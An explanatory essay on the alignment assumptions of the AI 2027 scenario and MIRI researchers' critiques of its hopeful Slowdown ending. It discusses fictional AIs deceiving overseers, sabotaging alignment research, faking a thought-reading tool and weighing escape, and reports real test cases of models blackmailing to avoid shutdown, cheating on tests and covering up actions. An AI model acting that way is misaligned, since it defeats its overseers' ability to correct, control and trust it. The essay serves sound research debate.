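# The MIRI critique of alignment in the AI 2027 scenario

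## What AI 2027 assumes about alignment

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence could develop between 2025 and 2030, and how people could lose control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote a similar forecast in 2021 and joined OpenAI a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster, and Larsen previously did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The title refers to the year the authors then thought most likely for human-level AI, though their median guesses were somewhat later. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an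 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research, so each generation helps to build the next. During 2027 its models go from automating programming to the edge of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals one of the models in February. By September OpenBrain's lead time, meaning how long it could pause without a rival overtaking it, has fallen to two months. That month it builds Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, and the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The story then splits according to whether a committee of executives and officials decides to slow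 down.

In the Race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives its overseers a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool works in every test case and falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. The government and the military come to depend on Agent-5 during 2028. A peace deal then replaces the misaligned American and Chinese AIs with a joint successor that secretly serves them both. In Lifland's retelling in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030.

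In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months, changes its methods and gets an aligned superintelligence. By 2030 poverty is disappearing and people are setting out to settle the solar system, under a world government that the United States plainly controls.

### How the AIs go wrong

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain writes its intentions into a document called the Spec and trains each model to follow it. OpenBrain has no way to check whether the training worked, because a model that has internalized the Spec and a model that follows it for now to serve some other goal would both behave well.

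In AI 2027, early models tell researchers what they want to hear. Agent-3, which arrives in March 2027, also covers up evidence of failure and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but nobody can tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or a better liar. AI 2027 attributes the problem to grading. OpenBrain can reward honesty where it can check the answer, as on well-defined machine learning tasks. On other tasks, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one.

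In a long note on the AI Futures Project's website, *AI 2027* explains how flattery develops into more serious misalignment. OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and the scenario assumes that this works. Much heavier training on long, difficult tasks then weakens the effect of that earlier training. Acquiring information and resources helps with nearly any task, as does impressing people. At first, the model pursues these things to be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose each time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step, and the model comes to pursue these things for their own sake. Its concept of honesty also shifts, until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. At this stage Agent-3 is misaligned, but it is not plotting anything and mostly does its job.

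Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of the same training. The collective of its copies realizes that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and starts to deceive on purpose. Roughly, it wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It gives no weight to human preferences. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because if it stays, OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5. Meanwhile, it holds back on the small part of alignment research that might fix or expose its misalignment.

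A change in how the models reason makes the deception hard to see. The AIs of 2025 write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words that people can read, before they answer or act. Agent-3 and Agent-4 also use neuralese, reasoning that passes along inside the model as numbers people cannot read. A token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The vectors inside a model hold thousands of numbers each, so feeding them back directly could transmit over 1,000 times more information. AI 2027 reports no known use of neuralese in leading companies' best models at the time of publication. It adds that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story would be considerably more optimistic. The pessimistic half of the scenario therefore depends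 partly on a guess that companies will adopt neuralese.

Because Agent-4 reasons in neuralese, the safety team has only indirect evidence that it is misaligned. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though it had been working to sabotage them. Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But probes also raise false alarms, and the rival company DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027. In the Slowdown ending, the committee then votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

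### The alignment plan in the Slowdown ending

To confirm its suspicions, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, which forces them to write to each other in English. Weaker models search the messages for lies, and OpenBrain uses those lies to train a lie detector. Several dozen outside researchers join, quintupling the company's expertise in aligning advanced AI. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a neural network is computing from its internals, and to have hidden the results for use on its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

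The company then builds Safer-1. It goes back to the base model behind Agent-2, removes the neuralese and has the new system think in English. It avoids training the thoughts to look nice, since that would teach the model to disguise them. Software rewords the reasoning to break up any hidden code, and on large tasks separate copies make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is much the same as before, but the company can use it as a researcher because people can read its plotting. These changes make it less capable than Agent-4, so it speeds up AI research 20 times rather than 70.

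The researchers then use Safer-1 as a test bed. They try one training environment after another and read the resulting chains of thought to see where training instilled the Spec and where it did not. They produce many misaligned models and learn from each. By January 2028 they have a method that, the AI Futures Project writes, "actually incentivizes the right goals and principles", and they use it to produce Safer-2.

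The authors do not say what the method is. They offer a list, which they call brief and incomplete, of techniques it might include:

- limiting what the model knows about its own situation during parts of training, so that it has less chance to fake good behaviour;
- setting AIs to debate each other, along with other ways of supervising work that people cannot easily check;
- attacking the model to provoke bad behaviour, and building deliberately misaligned models to test the defences on;
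- spending perhaps 40% of the computing budget on alignment training where OpenBrain had spent 1%.

Much of this was already in OpenBrain's April 2027 plan for Agent-3, which included debate, adversarial testing and deliberately misaligned models, and did not work. The larger budget is new, but the approach depends mostly on the readable thoughts. If a chain of thought faithfully shows a model's goals, researchers can see each failure and correct for it. Otherwise they have to judge the model by how it appears, as the makers of Agent-3 did.

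The Slowdown Ending also depends on readable models being capable enough. Safer-2 roughly matches the Agent-4 of October, so the handicap of thinking in English disappears within about three months. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ending needs transparent AIs that reach the level of a superhuman researcher, as well as optimistic assumptions about alignment. The post's doubts that they could reach that level relied on model data that are now more than a year old, but the requirement still applies.

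Once OpenBrain has Safer-2, it gives up on human-readable reasoning. Safer-3 has an advanced architecture like Agent-4's, which Safer-2 can follow but people cannot. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, and AI 2027 envisions the chain continuing indefinitely, with each model overseen by the ones before it.

| Model | In place by | Who can follow its reasoning | Aligned? | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
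| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Neither people nor Agent-3 | No, and deceptive | 50x, later 70x |
| Safer-1 | November 2027 | People | No | 20x |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | People | Yes | About that of Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Safer-2 | Researchers accept the safety case | 200x |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Earlier models, if the chain holds | Yes, but staff cannot be sure | No figure given |

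This handover resembles the one that failed earlier. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as supervising Agent-4 and making some attempt to align it to the Spec. The attempt failed partly because Agent-3 could not tell success from failure, and partly because OpenBrain's leaders would not give up performance for safety. In the Slowdown ending, the leaders have changed their minds and the supervisor is aligned, but a weaker model still has to judge a stronger one.

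In AI 2027, AIs do most of the intellectual work on alignment and all of the coding. The scenario estimates that without them, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years. The humans read experiment reports and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), argue with each other and decide whether to go on. A footnote adds that OpenBrain enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, believing it can keep Agent-4 under control. This is hard to reconcile with Agent-4's shutdown a paragraph earlier. It also means that a system already known to sabotage alignment research helps build its replacement.

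OpenBrain has an aligned Safer-2 three months after the vote, and superintelligence follows in April 2028, only four months later than in the Race ending. The pause still uses up OpenBrain's lead. The company recovers it because the President uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

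Safer-4 is aligned, but the people who built it do not know that, and their opinions are mixed. The safety case seems sound and the tests suggest that current techniques would catch a scheming model, but AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests. The alignment team believes it has "just one shot" because, if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Some of the staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

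### How the authors chose the assumption

The authors wrote the Race ending first and say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the Slowdown ending to show "a more hopeful way things could end" from roughly the same premises. They warn at the branching point that the Slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and add at the very end that they do not endorse many of the actions in it and think it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Max Harms of MIRI, who admired the scenario and was writing in a personal capacity, went further in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in that ending.

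AI 2027 presents this ending as a best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with luck, hard technical work, and decent people winning the power struggles. Its authors also wanted to hear from optimists. To them, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and they asked the companies to write down their own version, even if it was only ten pages long.

The Slowdown ending describes how humans could stay in control, supposing that they do, so it can be a good answer to that question even if the story is unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team found the exercise useful and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident of disaster than they were. But presenting two endings side by side can suggest that they are equally likely, which the team did not intend.

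AI 2027 bases its dates and takeoff speed on numerical forecasts, but it has no such model for alignment. The team worked out at a whiteboard what the AIs would want at each point in the story and why, then published its list of hypotheses as a supplement on possible AI goals. Asked how the team had decided that the AIs would be misaligned at all, Lifland said it was probably "the median view of our team going in", and that such views are hard to shift. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. From memory, he put the team's confidence in the particular goals it gave the AIs at perhaps 10 or 20%, which is not an estimate of how likely misalignment is in general. He described the scenario's named alignment techniques as one plausible route, which the team would defend in argument but did not expect events to follow.

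The team spent a while trying to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they could not produce one that seemed realistic to them. A longer pause needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to make. They kept the short pause, so alignment in the hopeful branch had to be a problem that OpenBrain could solve before DeepCent caught up. The team's 2026 scenario, AI 2040, relaxes the deadline through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported would stretch development over perhaps a decade.

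## Why MIRI researchers doubt the technical fix

MIRI's researchers believe that alignment is much harder than a problem a company can solve in two or three months. MIRI researcher Max Harms responded to AI 2027 on 9 April 2025, a few days after it came out. MIRI published the response in a series where each piece represents only the views of its named authors. Harms agrees with most of the scenario. AI 2027 presents a strong chance that all humans will be dead, or as good as dead, within six years. Harms's best guess is the same, with the loss of control falling mostly in 2028. Harms has told many people to read AI 2027 and calls most of the disagreements quibbles.

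The Slowdown ending is the main exception. Harms considers only the Race ending realistic and calls the Slowdown ending "an exercise in hope". Harms likes such exercises, and counts an earlier Harms research agenda among them, but wants writers to label them. AI 2027 had already flagged its own optimism, so the remaining disagreement is one of degree. Harms guesses that the ending is even less realistic than AI 2027 suggests.

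Harms's post goes through the scenario month by month and makes its technical objections in a few sentences, among remarks on Taiwan, Donald Trump and humanoid robots, without setting out a full technical case. Some of the reasoning behind the objections appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from AI published on the institute's website in February 2025. Unlike the post, *The Problem* represents the institute's views. It reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

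### Choosing models that seem safe

Harms approves of OpenBrain's steps to keep Safer-1's reasoning readable, but sees danger when people "start selecting hard for agents that seem safe". This is what some safety researchers call the Most Forbidden Technique, optimizing a model against the tool meant to reveal its faults. A model can pass because it has no bad thoughts or because the tool cannot detect the ones it has.

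An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models, and only 10 are aligned. Of the 990 misaligned models, 940 plot openly in their reasoning, and 50 have reasoning that looks innocent. The company reads every model's reasoning, discards the models that look bad, and tests the rest again. Each round removes 90% of the remaining open plotters, but none of the 50 other misaligned models and none of the aligned ones.

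| Round | Models tested | Rejected | Left | Misaligned among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 846 | 154 | 144 |
| 2 | 154 | 85 | 69 | 59 |
| 3 | 69 | 8 | 61 | 51 |

The check catches 85% of the misaligned models in the first round. In a fourth round, it would reject about one model in 61. The company would probably take the low rejection rate as a sign of success, although five in six of the remaining models would be misaligned.

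The outcome depends almost entirely on the 50 models that can hide. If all 990 plotted in plain words, three rounds would leave 10 aligned models and one misaligned one. The steps Harms praises help keep the number of hidden plotters small. OpenBrain also tries out its training environments for only about two months, which is much weaker selection than rewarding a model for nice thoughts at every step of training. But OpenBrain uses what it reads in one round to design the next, so it could produce more hidden plotters as well as keep the ones it has. AI 2027 warns about training the thoughts directly, but Harms wanted a more explicit warning that choosing models by how safe they seem carries the same danger.

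MIRI argues more generally that when developers reject candidate AIs for dangerous patterns of thought, they can drive those thoughts "underground" and lose the warning signs they would need later. MIRI adds that a neural network has no separate "badness" circuits to watch, because the thinking that makes an AI dangerous is the same thinking that makes it useful. The same behavior could look like power-seeking in one setting and "good hustle" in another. Someone reading Safer-1's plans would face this problem constantly, since an ambitious research plan and a plan to gain influence share many steps.

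### Interpretability and corrigibility

Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later rather than trying to write down everything it values. Harms sees this as something like corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its overseers correct, change or shut it down. To Harms, the humans in AI 2027 seem to be counting on mechanistic interpretability instead. Harms supports that research but wonders why the humans did not put more weight on Agent-4's approach.

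Harms had proposed such an approach the year before, in an agenda called Corrigibility as Singular Target. The idea is to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, whereas other proposals add it as a constraint on an AI that pursues human values. Developers would then not have to get everything right on the first try, because the AI would let them fix their mistakes.

MIRI argues that an AI pursuing one goal would have reason to resist being given another, because pursuing the new goal would do little to achieve the old one. It would have reason to resist being shut down for the same reason. MIRI therefore expects capable, goal-directed systems to resist correction by default, so developers who give a powerful AI the wrong goal may get no chance to replace it.

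This objection is a weaker criticism of the Slowdown ending than the one about selection, because in that ending OpenBrain relies mainly on reading what the models write and only secondarily on their internals. The comparison with Agent-5 is also loose, since an AI could refuse to let Agent-4 rewrite it and still work to make the world safe for Agent-4. Harms does not claim that corrigibility would have saved the ending. The earlier exercise in hope that Harms mentions is the Corrigibility as Singular Target agenda.

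Full mechanistic interpretability looks further away than it did in April 2025. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work and now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months. These changes do not contradict AI 2027, in which Agent-4 mostly solves interpretability, but they make it less likely that people would solve it without Agent-4's help.

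### A messy mix of desires

AI 2027 gives Agent-4 a fairly short list of drives, such as succeeding at research and gaining influence. Harms finds a liking for success plausible as a basic goal, but thinks it more likely that early general AIs will resemble humans and have a "messy hodgepodge of random desires" for things that happened to go along with a good score in training. The AI 2027 team was not very confident in its list either.

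MIRI bases the same expectation on how developers make AI. They train a network until its behaviour scores well instead of designing its goals, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection selected only for passing on genes, but it produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. That taste reliably led them to good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goals, which work in familiar conditions but fail when a more intelligent AI has new options.

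This would make the Safer-2 plan harder to carry out. A model with a hundred small desires might reason in line with the Spec in every environment OpenBrain's researchers try, because none of those environments brings the desires into conflict with the Spec. Harms also expects self-improving AIs to make each generation more consistent than the last, until one comes close to maximizing a single thing. The researchers could read an early model's thoughts correctly and still not know what its successors would want.

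MIRI adds that many of these problems do not show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on "the first critical try". OpenBrain's alignment team believes much the same about Safer-4.

Other researchers dispute the analogy with evolution. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The post accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that the book's arguments fit any probability between 10% and 90%. It points out that most people still want children, and want their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor, so evolution's objective has carried over to modern life fairly well. Language models also start with an advantage, because they have already learned the concept of following instructions from their training text. Models trained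 to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming.

The argument about language models seems stronger than the one about children. People who want children often stop at one or two when they could raise more, and a gap of that size between the intended goal and the actual one might be enough to cause the disaster MIRI fears. But AI developers can point to a concept their models already understand, which evolution had no way to do with its creatures.

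### Leaving alignment research to AIs

AIs do most of the thinking in the Slowdown ending, and Soares doubts that this can work. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a 2026 comment by Soares on the AI 2027 team's later scenario. In the comment, Soares predicts that humans working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods and that people should back off, but expects people to push on instead of listening.

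This is close to Harms's worry about selection, except that the company would be selecting research results rather than models. A company two months ahead of its rival would have strong reason to prefer an AI that produced a convincing plan over one that kept reporting that the problem was too hard, which would look like a poor researcher.

Soares has held a version of this view for years. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which summarizes an exchange that began in late 2022, he thinks that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would itself be dangerous by default. The 2025 book argues that an AI of human ability could not solve alignment, and that people could not trust one that surpassed humanity's geniuses until they had already solved alignment.

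*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes two possible solutions. Developers might build AIs as trustworthy as the best humans and run, for example, 10,000 of them at ten times human speed. Or they might start with a much less trustworthy AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert a year. They would ask it to build an AI that could be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on. Several weaker AIs could grade a stronger one together, or they could train it on questions whose answers they know and it does not, such as forecasts of events that have already happened. No AI in the chain would have to align one much smarter than itself. AI 2027 relies on the same reasoning when Safer-2 oversees Safer-3.

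A commenter on the post objected that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Software can catch that cheating by checking whether the model has altered the tests, but no comparable check exists for whether a change to an AI makes it more trustworthy. The author replied that people only have to align the first AI in the chain, whose work they can still evaluate. Much of the dispute is about whether that first AI's good behaviour on research that people can grade would carry over to alignment research that they cannot.

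Experiments have begun to test the part that people can grade. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on tests the automated researchers had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the AIs human ideas to start from did not help.

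These results weaken the claim that AIs of roughly this level can contribute little to alignment, but they barely affect Soares's argument. Chen and colleagues chose failures that a benchmark can score, and they acknowledge that an automated researcher can be dangerous when fallible human judgement is the only check on its errors. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". OpenBrain has to accept or reject Safer-3 and Safer-4 without a benchmark for superintelligence.

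Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned and thinks that handing research over to AIs is a very good plan. But people must first align the AI researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems, and in a race there may not be enough time. Hubinger's main worry is heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. AI 2027 explains the misalignment of Agent-3 and Agent-4 similarly. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%, far below MIRI's 90%. In late 2025 Hubinger still considered it the most concerning source and thought that developers had barely encountered it.

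### Whether alignment training carries over

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training out this behavior. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished their initial training before the dilemmas became public and so could not recognize them.

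The obvious method was to train Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

The researchers then tried quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of these examples produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

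In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

For the dispute over AI 2027, the comparison between training methods matters more than the low final rates. Training on imitation dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while hardly reducing it overall. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from its training, that model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This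 is a mild but real case of what Harms warned about, because the developers had improved the model mostly in the situations they were testing.

Training on the advice data and the stories changed how models acted in situations very unlike the training examples, and the model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. These results count against the stronger MIRI view that training only changes surface behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. This supports MIRI's argument that examples of good behaviour do not settle what a model values, but it also shows that developers can influence those values by other means, such as these documents.

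Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. After training on the constitution, their models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The team does not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, and does not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

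Seven months later, Lindsey, who worked at the same company, was more pessimistic. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

Lindsey also reports that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Safer-1 could do more of its thinking without writing it down, OpenBrain's researchers would miss more of the failures they need to learn from.

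## Whether the AIs and the governments would behave as depicted

Even with a readable Safer-1, the Slowdown ending requires Agent-4 to stay in its data centre until OpenBrain shuts it down, and a committee worried about China to choose a pause. Harms doubts that either would happen. These doubts are easier to compare with events than the technical ones, because company leaders and officials spent much of 2026 arguing in public about whether to slow down.

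### Whether Agent-4 would stay

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays put in both endings. Harms expects an AI that capable to foresee the shutdown and leave first.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered this and judged that Agent-4 would probably lose more than it gained by leaving. A similar argument appears in the replies to Harms's post, and Lifland gave a longer version on AXRP in August 2026. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that left would fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. The more it spread to make up the difference, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it.

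An AI that stayed would keep the company's chips and could also gain influence. Lifland expects executives to start taking strategic advice from an AI they trust, because those who did would visibly outperform the rest. Within months the AI might be making nearly all the strategic decisions. Officials would probably follow a little later, for the same reasons. The AI would also lose very little by waiting. In the Race ending, people have lost any real chance of regaining control by the end of 2027, but the AIs do not move against them until 2030. Lifland said the team had not thought much about the exact timing, but that by waiting a few years the AIs would lose only a tiny share of the resources they could eventually have.

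Staying is still risky for Agent-4 in the story. OpenBrain catches it sabotaging research, and the committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to carry on in one and to slow down in the other. If Agent-4 had foreseen a vote that close and put its chances at about even, leaving would have been the better choice only if it offered better than even odds. Harms's objection therefore holds only if Agent-4 could have seen a shutdown coming and had good prospects if it left.

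Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why they might be wrong:

- Agent-4 might find it hard to align its successor.
- Discovery might not cost it much, because a company in a race could apply hasty fixes that did not work.
- Copies outside the company could act faster, since they would not need human approval.

Lifland thinks the difficulty of aligning a successor may be the strongest reason for an AI to leave. An AI that cannot pass on its goals will lose out to its replacement even if nobody catches it, so it risks less by leaving.

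The number of leading companies also matters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that if three companies were evenly matched, an AI that took over one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland was unsure, because the government might come to trust one company more than the others. He added that more companies would make leaving less attractive for an AI, since people could switch to other AIs and use them to watch for the one that had left.

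Harms also thought it plausible that some of the public would come to see AIs as people who deserve release and rights. Harms argued that some AIs would then seek that status, because rights make it easier to gain power and achieve goals. A commenter replied that the public had so far strongly resisted the idea. An AI that could win its freedom openly would have less reason to escape.

### Whether misalignment would be visible

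In AI 2027, visible failures become rarer with training, until the safety team has only ambiguous signs to go on. Harms expects widespread, obvious failures that developers patch without fixing the underlying cause. One commenter expected developers to eliminate the failures, and Harms conceded that this disagreement rested mostly on each side's prior expectations.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial. In Harms's version they would have much more evidence, but it might not change their minds, because people who have patched many failures may well expect to patch the next one. In the Race ending, for example, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little after the vote to continue, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

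The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Anthropic's training on imitation dilemmas patched the tested behaviour, as Harms expects, and left the rest harder to detect, as in AI 2027. Many failures have stayed visible, including the attacks on real computer systems that Anthropic's interpretability team described. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff consider their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release, although those employees may be as worried about misuse as about misalignment.

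So far this looks more like Harms's version than the commenter's. It is only weak evidence against AI 2027, because failures in that scenario also stay visible until the models become good enough to hide them.

### Why Agent-4 succeeds where people failed

OpenBrain fails to align Agent-4, but Agent-4 then aligns Agent-5 on roughly its first attempt. Filan objected to Lifland that if alignment is really hard for people, it will probably be really hard for AIs too.

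Lifland agreed that the two were correlated. He noted that Agent-4 holds back some of its capabilities work to gain time for the problem, although it cannot hold back much. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts far more research effort into aligning its successor than the humans had put into aligning Agent-4, by his guess at least 1,000 times as much after adjusting for quality.

That guess looks modest given the scenario's figures. In the Race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million people. OpenBrain has about 10 alignment researchers with access to the project. If Agent-4 spent only a thousandth of its time on aligning Agent-5, it would do 1,800 times as many human-equivalent hours of work as they do.

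However, counting hours of labour probably overstates the progress on alignment. The same AI copies speed up AI research overall by only about 50 times, because there is not enough computing power for their experiments. If alignment research depends on experiments to the same degree, much of the extra labour would be wasted.

Trust may matter as much as effort. OpenBrain also has many copies of Agent-3, but its researchers cannot rely on them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so all the work has to wait for human judgement. Agent-4's copies have much the same goals and can divide the work among themselves.

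Lifland also mentioned some other possible explanations, but doubted that they applied to this story:

- **Copying goals.** An AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people find it to instil new ones. But Agent-4 does not copy its goals. It gives Agent-5 a different one, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4.
- **Goals that arise anyway.** Training might push any capable AI towards seeking power and resources, so that Agent-4 would hardly have to do anything. Filan objected that Agent-4 would want power for Agent-4, while Agent-5 would want it for Agent-5. Lifland accepted the point.
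- **Gradual change.** An AI that improved itself in small steps could check at each one that its goals had survived. Filan replied that developers usually train a large new model from scratch.

The last of these may fit the story better than Lifland remembered. Kokotajlo and colleagues first describe Agent-5 as arguably a completely new paradigm, but later have Agent-4 untangle its own circuits and rewrite much of its network as readable code. In a footnote, they refer to making Agent-5 "from Agent-4's weights", the numbers that determine how the network behaves. An AI that understood its own workings this well could check what it was preserving, which OpenBrain's researchers could not.

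The difficulty of alignment also affects whether Agent-4 would try to escape. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, Agent-4 could not count on controlling Agent-5 and would have more reason to escape, as Harms expects. If a huge research effort is enough to solve alignment, staying makes sense for Agent-4. An aligned Safer-2 could then put in the same kind of effort on behalf of people, which makes the later steps of the Slowdown ending more plausible, though it would not help OpenBrain build an aligned Safer-2 in the first place.

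### How much lead there is to spend

AI 2027 places OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind it in late 2025, before DeepCent narrows its gap to two months. Harms called it "very wrong" to treat the nearest competitors as three or more months behind, and expected the gap to be less than two months. Researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal them, so the leader's progress helps its competitors advance too. In AI 2027 the gaps widen instead, because the company with the best AI can use it to make the next one.

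The table shows how a pause changes the leader's position. It assumes that the leader makes no progress during the pause and that the rival needs as long to close the gap as the leader took to open it.

| Rival behind by | After a two-month pause | After a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Leader 7 months ahead | Leader 6 months ahead |
| 3 months | Leader 1 month ahead | Level |
| 2 months | Level | Leader 1 month behind |
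| 1 month | Leader 1 month behind | Leader 2 months behind |

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a large enough lead over its American rivals to pause for two or three months without any of them passing it, but with the lead Harms expects, at least one would pass it during such a pause. The scenario's outcome against DeepCent roughly matches the table, since by December 2027 OpenBrain has used up its two-month lead and the two companies' AIs are about equally capable.

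The Slowdown ending avoids the problem within the United States because the President closes the five trailing American projects about a month into the pause. The companies' leaders agree, accepting token payments for their computing power and bringing no lawsuits. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. AI 2027 says that if they resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

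Harms's objection also applies to the bargain, because that consent would be harder to get in a closer race. A company one month behind would have caught up by the time the President called, and its leaders would have less reason to give up their own project. The company might also be running a model as dangerous as Agent-4.

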